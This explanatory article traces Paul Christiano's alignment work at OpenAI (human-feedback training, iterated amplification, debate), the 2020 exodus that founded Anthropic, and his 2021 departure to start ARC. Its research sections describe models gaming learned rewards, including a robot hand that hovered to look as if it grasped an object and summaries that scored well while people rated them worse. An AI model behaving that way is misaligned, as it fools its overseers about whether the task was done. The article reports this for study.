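# Paul Christiano's 2021 departure from OpenAI and the founding of the Alignment Research Center

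## Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. He left at the end of January 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. His departure is easily confused with that of a group of colleagues who had resigned some weeks earlier and went on to found Anthropic.

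AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Christiano prefers a narrower term, intent alignment. He told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that a system is aligned in this sense if it is trying to do what its operators want. Such a system can still make mistakes. In the same interview, he guessed that the risk of failing at alignment makes humanity's future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation.

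Researchers approach alignment in two ways. In applied alignment research, they use experiments and engineering to try to make an existing model behave as intended. In theoretical (or conceptual) alignment research, they devise methods and look for flaws in them through argument and mathematics, before or without training large models. Christiano did both at OpenAI, and the balance between them was a large part of why he left.

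On his website, Christiano lists a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how programs generalise from data. He finished it in 2017, and by June of that year he was publishing from OpenAI. The company had started in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its researchers trained programs to play the video game Dota, control robots and, increasingly, write text. It had nothing to sell until 2020, when it began charging outside developers for access to GPT-3, a large language model, through an online interface (an API).

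### Learning from human comparisons

Christiano's best-known work from these years is on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward, which somebody has to define with a formula. That formula is easy to write for winning a game, but nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg, an example from the 2017 paper described below. A program trained on a rough substitute tends to find ways of scoring well without doing the task.

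RLHF replaces the formula with a learned model. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score outputs. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model so that its outputs score highly. Developers can repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons as the outputs improve.

The middle step has a simple mathematical form. If the reward model gives output A the score R(A) and output B the score R(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

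exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings likewise predicts how often one beats the other.

Earlier researchers had tried learning from human preferences on small problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to the deep neural networks of the day. METR, an AI evaluation organisation that began as a project of ARC, credits Christiano with leading the research in its short biography of him, *Paul Christiano*. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, later took over Christiano's team at OpenAI. Another co-author, Dario Amodei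 of OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic.

The experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, and hid the true score from the learning program. In most runs, contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm watched two clips of a second or two each and chose the one that looked closer to the goal, which took them three to five seconds. With 700 such choices per task, the program came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks. Atari was harder, but after 5,500 choices per game the program had learned a good deal in most of the seven games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some. With human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for a day's training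 on an Atari game.

The more informative test was a task with no score. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that they also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick by hand and got a clumsier flip.

Two failures from the same project relate to Christiano's later concerns. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, one Pong program learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical volleys. In that test, a program with access to the true score made the choices in place of people. In the second failure, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera. The people judging the clips rewarded it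 because it appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge, but a fix like that depends on someone noticing the problem.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) next applied the method to text, including summaries. When summarizing, the model mostly copied sentences from the source, which the hired labellers liked and the researchers did not. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers. A footnote in the paper describes the work as a joint project of OpenAI's Reflection team, with Christiano as team lead.

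The task was to summarise Reddit posts in under 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Labellers compared 64,832 pairs of summaries. They agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73 percent), so the earlier mismatch between the two groups had gone. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Some of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65 percent of the time. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, which they had never trained on.

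Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days, and labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how the method fails. A reward model learns to approximate human judgment from a limited number of examples, so a main model trained hard enough against it will find summaries that it scores too highly. To limit this, they subtracted a penalty of β × log(p/q) from the reward, where p is the probability that the model now gives to a summary, q is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning, and β sets the penalty's strength. A large β keeps the model near its starting point. They then trained several models with progressively weaker penalties and asked labellers to judge the summaries. With more optimisation, the summaries first improved and then got worse,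 although the reward model predicted that they would keep improving. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

RLHF went on to become a standard stage in the training of commercial chatbots, beginning with ChatGPT in 2022.

### Iterated amplification and debate

RLHF depends on people who can tell which of two outputs is better. People can do this for summaries of a Reddit post, but they mostly can't for plans to secure a large computer network, and a model trained on their approval may then learn only to produce plans that look good to them. In 2018, OpenAI published two proposals for addressing this problem, iterated amplification and debate, both of which have AI systems help with the supervision. Christiano was first author of the amplification proposal and a co-author of the debate proposal, whose first author was his colleague Geoffrey Irving.

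*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, which starts with a human expert H and a model X that at first answers at random. H breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of X, and combines the results into an answer. Together, H and the copies do slightly better than X alone, and X is trained to give their combined answers directly. H can then delegate harder subquestions to the improved X, and the process repeats. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (OpenAI, 2018) gives the example of a person defending a set of servers and routers. The person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, and can keep splitting until the question is whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If the method works,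 the final X's answers come close to those an enormous team of copies of H would have given, without any person having to judge the whole problem at once.

The evidence for it in 2018 was slight. The paper reports experiments on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links, with a hand-written program in place of the human. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments also show that the training can be stable even though X's target changes as X improves. But according to the paper, they don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems, which is one obvious place where the scheme could fail.

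*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes supervising AI through a zero-sum contest. Two AI agents answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but each agent gains by bringing up whatever the other has left out. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie in such a game than to refute a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question.

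An analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much work they take, shows how far a limited judge could get if the claim holds. A judge who can quickly check a finished answer can handle the class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is believed to be much larger. One example is counting the prime numbers below some enormous limit. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If she is lying about the whole, she must be lying about one of the halves, and Bob says which. She then splits that half the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

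In the first experiment, again a toy one, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. The theory was also limited, because the honest debater might have to simulate another AI system for an exponential number of steps and the argument covered only deterministic systems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later introduced rules under which the honest side needs far fewer steps (a polynomial number) and which also cover systems that behave randomly.

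### The Reflection team

Both proposals were part of the programme of OpenAI's Reflection team, which Irving mentions in *Why I joined AISI* that he ran before Christiano. Irving's slides for a 2019 talk, *Safety at OpenAI*, divide OpenAI into capability, safety and policy, and list Reflection as one of four safety subteams. Of the other three, Clarity tried to interpret what goes on inside neural networks, Robustness worked on behaviour that goes wrong even under the right objective, and Foresight studied how networks change as they grow. Reflection's job was to learn what people want by asking them questions, and to get answers they would still endorse "after reflection".

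Irving also told his audience about a weakness he saw in amplification and debate. He expected that debate could align agents much stronger than the judge if the judge was above some threshold, but that below it a debate would get nowhere or end in disaster. Humans seemed to him uncomfortably close to that threshold. He called this mostly an educated guess and said Christiano shared it.

To find out, the team had to study people. Irving recalled in AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) that he hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates between humans. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, covers the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a tricky physics question argued for different answers, one honestly and one not, in front of a judge who didn't understand it. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when an ice cube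 with a large air bubble inside melts while floating in water. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes.

Free-form debates fell well short of that, even with clever judges who spent about an hour. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. The team changed the rules so that each round focused on one disputed claim, but dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity by saying, when challenged, that they had meant something else. The next rule let a debater question several copies of the opponent who could not confer, so that shifting meanings would show up as contradictions. With human players the team could only approximate this, for instance by putting two people on each side. This helped, but by then the team was working on a harder problem,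 in which a dishonest debater could make an argument so large that the honest debater knew it contained an error but could not say where.

Human debates have gone better since. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments in which members of New York University's debate team argued about a story the judges had not read. The judges did significantly better than when they listened to a single adviser, though the experiments covered only one domain. Theoretical work also continues, including *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

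Irving left OpenAI after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024), and later led a team at DeepMind. He is still listed among the main researchers on the debate experiments of late 2019. The summarisation paper of September 2020 thanks him for guidance on "earlier iterations" and names Christiano as team lead, so the handover happened between those dates. Christiano wrote in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session he held in spring 2021, that Irving's departure had left him managing the alignment team, and that he would probably have gone back to theoretical work sooner without it.

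Christiano ran the language model alignment team but did not head all of OpenAI's safety work. His team had been one of four safety subteams in Irving's chart, and it had seven people in the autumn of 2020.

Christiano did think the job was worth doing. In the same session he said he had stayed at OpenAI so long largely to help start an applied alignment effort there. He saw a reasonable chance that alignment fails for the mundane reason that developers do it poorly under pressure at the critical time, and he thought a practised team was the best protection against that. If alignment instead needs big new ideas, someone still has to test them on real models and put them to use.

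### The hiring post of October 2020

Christiano made the case for such a team in October 2020, about four months before he left, in an online post titled *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. The post is the clearest record of how he saw the work at that time.

His first argument, he wrote, was that GPT-3 was similar enough to a prosaic form of artificial general intelligence that his team could work on key alignment problems without relying on conjecture or speculative analogies. For some years he had used "prosaic AI" to mean advanced AI built by scaling up known machine learning methods, without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. If AI arrives that way, the systems to worry about will resemble those researchers already have. He told applicants that the work was not just practice, because systems like GPT-3 could pose an existential risk if scaled up, and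 he expected successful research to reduce that risk directly.

The second argument was commercial. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, and OpenAI was selling it to customers who mostly wanted something else, such as help with a task. This mismatch was a clear case of misalignment, and it mattered to OpenAI financially, so an alignment team that reduced it would have the attention of the people deploying the model. The team would also get practice in taking an idea from a sketch to a working product.

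One commenter objected that he could imagine paying for the best possible text predictor, but not for one that OpenAI had muddied with its own notion of helpfulness. Christiano agreed that plain GPT-3 is better for predicting internet text, but said few of the API's customers wanted to do that. He thought imitating a person who is trying to help was a better target than imitating a person who is writing an article, even though "helpful" is hard to define.

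Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a long-standing pessimist about alignment, had deeper doubts. The post quotes him as calling the summarisation work relevant to real alignment problems, but Christiano added in the comments that this was no endorsement. He wrote that Yudkowsky still thought the team "pretty doomed" because, in Yudkowsky's view, it was only moving the most important difficulties into the part of the plan that stayed vague. Christiano thought the approach might work. He looked forward to a time when either his team had convinced MIRI that aligning prosaic AI was plausible, or MIRI had convinced his team that it wasn't.

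According to the post, the team spent about a fifth of its effort applying basic alignment methods to the API and three fifths on tasks too hard for people to evaluate unaided. For these harder tasks, it was training models to summarise more text than a human trainer has time to read. Weaker models working on short passages helped people oversee stronger models working on long ones, an approach similar to amplification. About 70 people outside the team supplied judgments and other input for training, and much of the engineering work was building software to assign their tasks.

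The last fifth of the team worked on human debates and on conceptual research into problems that nobody knows how to oversee. Theory, the work Christiano had trained for, therefore took up less than a fifth of the team he managed. It included what he thought was the biggest open problem, which was whether and how human overseers can use the knowledge a model picks up during training.

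## The departures of late 2020 that led to Anthropic

Two months after Christiano advertised for engineers, several of the people who had built GPT-3 left OpenAI. Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, led the group that left. He had worked with Christiano on human feedback, amplification and debate. Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

### The announcement and the exits

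OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020 in *Organizational update from OpenAI*. The company credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting its research direction with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. It said that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which they said would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Sam Altman, the chief executive, thanked him and looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come".

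Amodei had told the staff earlier that month that he was leaving, and OpenAI published part of his farewell, which was just as warm. He thanked Altman, said he was proud of their work, and added that everyone trying to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) had a duty to work together.

In the same post, OpenAI gave more responsibility to Mira Murati, who had led the launch of the GPT-3 API. As senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, she was to bring research, products and safety closer together. Altman wrote that the company's focus on research, especially safety research, had "never been stronger". The people leaving wanted fewer products and more research, but Murati planned to put the models carefully into products and learn about safe deployment from the experience.

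Jack Clark, the policy director, and Chris Olah, who worked on interpreting neural networks, announced on Twitter that they were leaving too. Readers gathered news of other departures in an online thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. The writer Gwern reported that Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann had left. According to their LinkedIn profiles, Amodei's sister Daniela left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. Not everyone who left that winter joined Anthropic. Jacob Jackson, also named in the thread, left to work on his own project. One commenter took the news as a sign that OpenAI was doing more to increase the risk from AI than he had thought, but he was waiting to see what Christiano and his team would do.

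Seven people count as Anthropic's founders: the two Amodeis, Clark, Olah, Brown, McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who worked on OpenAI's scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves as it grows). Estimates of the whole group that left OpenAI are larger and less exact. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted the Amodeis and at least nine others, while Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported that about a dozen other research alumni were joining the company.

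### Anthropic's launch

Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. It introduced itself on 28 May, in *Anthropic raises $124 million to build more reliable, general AI systems* (2021), with Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the investment. The other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google head Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

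The new company called itself "an AI safety and research company". It planned to spend the money on research that needs a lot of computing, to develop large AI systems that people can steer and interpret and that work reliably under unusual conditions. It also wanted to bring more human feedback into the training and use of such systems. It said the team's earlier research included GPT-3, the scaling laws and Christiano's 2017 project, "Learning from Human Preferences".

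Amodei said Anthropic would first make the research advances needed for "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy those systems for people's benefit. He expected to concentrate on research in the immediate term, which matches what OpenAI had been told in December. But his description also makes clear that Anthropic intended to build and deploy powerful models.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention OpenAI or explain why anyone left it. A Financial Times article published the same day, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021), traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, when research and commercial interests began to diverge.

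### Trust in OpenAI's leaders

Much fuller accounts came out in 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal published one in March, which the Greek newspaper To Vima carried in English. She interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Kevin Roose published another in The Atlantic on 29 September, based on more than 150 interviews for his book *The AGI Chronicles*. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, by 龙, summarizes Roose's account in detail in Chinese. Both journalists obtained some emails and memos from the time. The rest comes from what people remembered years later, and many of those people had a stake in one of the two companies.

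The quarrels they describe started in 2017. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, for a spreadsheet listing what each employee had contributed. Between 10 and 20 percent of the 60 employees then lost their jobs, including one future founder of Anthropic. Hagey reports that Amodei found the firings needlessly cruel.

That autumn, an adviser whom Amodei had hired gave a talk on how OpenAI might coordinate AI companies and, later, governments. Brockman saw the idea as a way to raise money and, according to Hagey, proposed selling AGI to all the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason, and considered quitting.

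Five people told Roose about the same idea, known inside OpenAI as the "Countries Plan". They described an auction in which the United States and other large powers would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually take such an important technology away from a private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it and use the money for development.

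In December 2017 Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives that the plan would make an arms race worse, could lead to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. But an OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had never considered selling AGI to any country, and had only briefly thought about becoming an international project. Another Chinese digest of Roose's article, 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), gives a sequence that would explain some of the disagreement. In its account, the executives first imagined a consortium of countries that would develop AGI together and share the gains, and the idea later turned into countries bidding for priority in using it. The email is good evidence that Amodei objected at the time to something he regarded as a sale, but weaker evidence of how seriously anyone else took the plan, which by Hagey's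 account the company discussed only briefly.

Musk left in early 2018 and Altman took charge. According to Hagey, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever because of the firings, and Amodei stayed on the condition that those two would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. The two promises don't strictly contradict each other, but the ability to fire the chief executive would give Brockman and Sutskever a good deal of the power that Amodei thought he had ruled out.

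Amodei began to keep track of times he believed Altman had misled him. Roose describes one from the private test of GPT-3, when Amodei asked for the list of customers Altman had approved. Altman sent him a list, and Amodei later said he had found a second, longer one that Altman hadn't mentioned.

The worst confrontation came a few months after November 2019, when Altman called both Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of plotting against him by getting colleagues to send the board bad reports about him. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, was on the board. The siblings denied the accusation. Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela Amodei brought in the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. According to Hagey, Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis started shouting at him. Altman remembers the exchange somewhat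 differently and says he accused them only of "political behavior".

No document settles who is right about that meeting. People outside the Amodeis' circle have given some support to their general complaint, though about later years. Murati, whom OpenAI promoted when Amodei left, told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and Sutskever said that Altman should not have his finger on the button, according to Karen Hao's reporting, recounted in Fortune (2025). Sutskever's view is stronger evidence because he had opposed Amodei in the early quarrels. In spring 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, several witnesses, including the former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. OpenAI dismissed Musk's own accusations at the trial as sour grapes from a competitor, according to The Philadelphia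 Inquirer (2026).

### Power and credit

Hagey concludes that the founders left over power and credit as well as safety. Her best example is the language project that produced the GPT models. Alec Radford, who had laid the groundwork for it, was leading it with Daniela Amodei when Brockman asked to join. Dario Amodei did not want him on it at all. Altman lobbied for Brockman, and Daniela offered to step down from leading the project rather than take him on. At a staff meeting, Dario then listed his reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified to have his preferences used in a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman gave way.

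Amodei also felt that others got the credit for his work. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and he was angry to learn that the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that he had not been invited to. He was also annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter, the company's statement of principles, on a podcast, because Amodei believed he had contributed more to it than Brockman had.

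When Amodei asked for a promotion in 2019, Altman set out the terms in an email to the board that November. Amodei would become vice president of research, report directly to Altman and get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return he had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on". The email is one of the few pieces of evidence from before the split. Its terms suggest that Amodei was already unhappy about recognition, and Altman about how Amodei treated other people's projects.

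Some colleagues had the second complaint too. One told Roose that Amodei had a habit of announcing that OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right, and that saying "because of safety" was a shortcut to winning any argument. This irritated people on other teams. By 2020 the Amodeis had their own circle, with private Slack channels. That March, Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing, and Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucracy to get her way. He had shown the review to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

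Roose found that OpenAI employees still privately describe the Amodeis as power-hungry, and as hypocrites who warn about AI while speeding up the race to build it.

### Microsoft and the commercial turn

Dario Amodei rejects the Financial Times's explanation, still in circulation, that the group left over the Microsoft deal. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was false, although there had been a lot of discussion about how to do the deal. He also denied leaving because he disliked commercialisation, and said he had helped to build GPT-3 and been involved in selling it. He disagreed over how a company should do such things, and thought it more productive to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own vision than to keep arguing with someone else's.

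The dates are fairly consistent with Amodei's denial that he left because of Microsoft's investment. Microsoft invested in July 2019, and he was negotiating a promotion a few months later, which seems unlikely if the investment had made the company intolerable to him.

According to Roose, the discussion of "how" was about whether Microsoft could veto a future acquisition of OpenAI. OpenAI had promised in its charter that if a safer project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. The most likely way to keep the promise was for the other project to acquire OpenAI, so Amodei insisted that Microsoft have no veto. Altman told him that Microsoft would not accept this. Amodei came to believe that Altman had given the point away to close the deal, or had never raised it, and had then lied to him about it. If that is right, the deal did contribute to the break, mostly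 by destroying what trust was left. But this is Amodei's belief about negotiations between other people, and neither journalist provides a record of what Altman told Microsoft.

There were also disputes over customers. In 2020, when the rapper Kanye West was behaving erratically in public, Altman met him and suggested giving him access to the private test of GPT-3. Clark stopped this. Roose also reports that Amodei disliked the decision to commercialise OpenAI, which he saw as a departure from its founding promise to work without needing to make money. That is hard to reconcile with what Amodei told Fridman, unless he objected to the extent of the commercialisation and not to selling models at all.

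According to Hagey, Amodei wrote a memo in his last weeks at OpenAI that divided AI companies into two types. A "market" company, like OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities that AGI brings. Amodei's ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market, so even his ideal included some commerce.

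OpenAI's answer to the commercial criticism is that only a for-profit structure could raise the money it needed. Altman testified to this in May 2026, as Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He was replying to Musk's charge that he and Microsoft had in effect stolen a charity. Anthropic's later history gives OpenAI's argument some support, because the company followed its $124 million with a round of $580 million and by 2026 was preparing to go public itself.

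### The negotiations

Amodei nearly left in 2019, when he thought about moving to DeepMind. According to Roose, Kaplan suggested that the people who cared about safety start a company together instead. By 2020, Amodei had a group of co-founders.

Before resigning, Amodei gave Altman conditions for staying, which Roose and Hagey report differently. Roose writes that Amodei asked for the safety team to have a veto over new products, expecting Altman to refuse but hoping the demand would push him to compromise. Hagey writes that Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, and that Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. Both accounts may be true. A veto would have given safety staff real control over what OpenAI released, and having Amodei report to the board would have protected them from Altman. Both demands would also have made Amodei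 much more powerful, so we can't tell from them whether he cared more about safety or power.

Meanwhile the seven had set up a secret Slack channel called BATNA, a business-school abbreviation for the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. When it was clear that Altman would not meet the conditions, they hired lawyers, and Daniela Amodei led the talks over what the participants called "the Divorce". According to Roose, the parties agreed on these terms:

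- For a few weeks, the founders could recruit the OpenAI employees they wanted. After that, they would not poach anyone for a year.
- They could take some internal research documents with them.
- Neither side would disparage the other in public.

The first term may explain why people were still leaving for Anthropic in January and February. Because of the last term, the friendly language of December 2020 is poor evidence of how anybody felt. That term also helps explain why the launch announcement did not mention OpenAI, and why outsiders had to rely for so long on guesses about Microsoft.

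At an all-staff video meeting in December, Altman gave an update on research and then handed over to Amodei, who said that he and six other leaders were resigning to start an organisation focused on safety. People in the chat wondered who would train GPT-4 and who their new manager would be. Clark typed "I love you all", and a moment later OpenAI removed all seven from the meeting. It also cancelled their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely. A few hours later the seven held their first video call as a company and drank a toast.

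The founders had no computers or data of their own yet, and had only recently dropped the name Sparrow Systems. But 量子位 reports that they had already discussed in the secret channel which researchers to bring, where to find money and how many GPUs they would need. In 2021 Amodei wrote of a laboratory of about 50 people and guessed that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. Anthropic grew far larger than that, with thousands of employees by the end of 2025.

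Former colleagues still disagree about whether Altman deceived Amodei, and about how much of the quarrel was over safety and how much over who would be in charge. They agree that a group then left OpenAI together and built a rival company to develop frontier AI models.

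## How Christiano left in January 2021 and what reasons he gave

Christiano stayed at OpenAI for a few weeks after the founders of Anthropic left. He left at the end of January 2021, by his own account in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021), which he published on 27 April. In the three months between, he planned and set up ARC, did some theoretical research and took time off.

Other sources are vaguer about the date. Christiano's website lists the OpenAI job but not when it ended. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, wrote in 2026 that he led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021. Those years fit a January 2021 departure, although Irving was running the Reflection team for part of that time. Some reference sites put the departure in October, which can't be right because he was still advertising jobs on his team in October 2020 and had been running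 ARC for months by October 2021.

He explained his decision in the online question-and-answer session, which ran on 30 April and 1 May 2021. A participant had noticed that a number of people left OpenAI around the same time as him, and asked whether there was a reason he could share and whether people interested in alignment should still apply to work there.

### The wish to return to theory

Christiano replied that he left largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions in alignment. He had generally expected to return to that work eventually, and he thought OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. Having to manage the team after Irving left had delayed him.

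His career makes the long-standing plan easy to believe. He told another participant that he had trained mostly as a theorist, spent some time learning about machine learning at the start of graduate school, and then decided to do applied work at OpenAI. Asked which work he was proudest of, he named making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it. He also named a line of theory that began before he joined the company, with a proposal for "approval-directed" agents, which would take whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. That theory led to iterated amplification, then to a clear picture of amplification's limits, and then to the project he had just started. His favourite of his own blog posts was the one on approval-directed agents, although he now saw that he hadn't understood where the difficulties were.

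He was much less specific about OpenAI's drawbacks, writing that there were "a variety of reasons" why it wasn't the best place for theory but listing none of them. Some of his other answers suggest what these reasons might have been, although he didn't connect those answers with his departure.

One likely reason is that theory takes sustained attention. Christiano thought theory and machine learning required fairly similar skills but different working habits. Machine learning research involves a lot of jumping between things, while theory requires following one line of reasoning for a long time and having some clever idea. He believed he would have been better at either one if he had done only that. At OpenAI he managed a team that trained large models and collected judgments from dozens of people, which must have left little room for long stretches of thought.

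Theoretical research also depends less on what OpenAI could offer. When someone asked whether new PhD graduates should try to become professors, Christiano leaned against universities for work on aligning large models, because such work benefits from "some connection to customers and resources". OpenAI had both, but a theorist working mostly on paper can do without them.

Independence may have been a third consideration. Christiano hoped to get ARC's methods adopted partly by consulting for AI companies and partly by advising people who were pressing those companies to take alignment seriously. He probably could not have advised those people freely as an OpenAI employee.

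Christiano's hiring post of October 2020 fits a little awkwardly with this account, since he left the team four months later. He did not say when he decided to leave, so he may not have decided by then. Even if he had, recruiting would have made sense, because he had stayed at OpenAI to get an applied alignment team going, and a larger team would be more likely to survive the loss of its manager.

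### Whether he had lost faith in the applied work

People could easily have concluded instead that Christiano may have gone back to inventing alignment methods because several years of putting them into practice had shown him they weren't good enough.

Christiano rejected this reading in a comment he wrote that spring under an essay on his research methodology. A reader had raised an objection to iterated amplification, which relies on people splitting hard questions into easier ones. A model may learn from its training data to translate between two languages, but if each of its supervisors knows only one of them, they can't check the translation by splitting up the question. The reader pointed out that people had been raising cases like this for years, and asked what had changed to make Christiano look for a different algorithm.

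He answered that he had stopped doing theory for a while to help get applied work going, and was now finally going back to it for various reasons. He said the reason was "definitely not" that he had come to believe the algorithms weren't ready.

The dates he gave in the same exchange support him. He thought he had probably always been able to describe how iterated amplification might fail, except perhaps briefly while writing up an early version. Until mid-2017, about when he started publishing from OpenAI, he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He therefore did most of his applied work there after becoming less optimistic about the algorithm, so a loss of faith in it can't easily explain why he left in January 2021.

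Christiano thought that alignment needed better algorithms, and would have had little reason to found ARC otherwise. But he had thought so for years. That belief gave him a reason to return to theory at some point, but it doesn't explain why he did so in January 2021.

### Why he left when he did

Christiano was reluctant to speak for the others who had left. He wrote that it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he had left around the same time, but that there had also been "multiple important coincidences", which he didn't describe. He then gave two ways the other departures had affected him.

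One reason Christiano gave was that many of the people he talked with at OpenAI had left, which made staying less useful to him and talking to people outside the company more useful. He didn't name any of them, but his frequent co-author Dario Amodei is an obvious candidate.

Losing these people probably mattered more to Christiano than it would have to someone who works mainly from publications. In the same session he said that talking with other researchers one to one is far more valuable than addressing a wide audience. He heard about new research mostly by word of mouth, because he knew the authors or someone sent him a link, and he rarely found much of value when he browsed conference proceedings. He also thought that people who already know what they want to work on, and whose projects one person can do, don't need a team much, though it is nice to have a community nearby. By early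 2021 he fit that description, and a good part of his community had left OpenAI.

The Anthropic split therefore contributed to Christiano's exit, but that doesn't mean he shared its founders' complaints about Altman and Brockman. He could have thought OpenAI's leaders were treating everyone well and still have had less reason to stay without the people he liked to think with.

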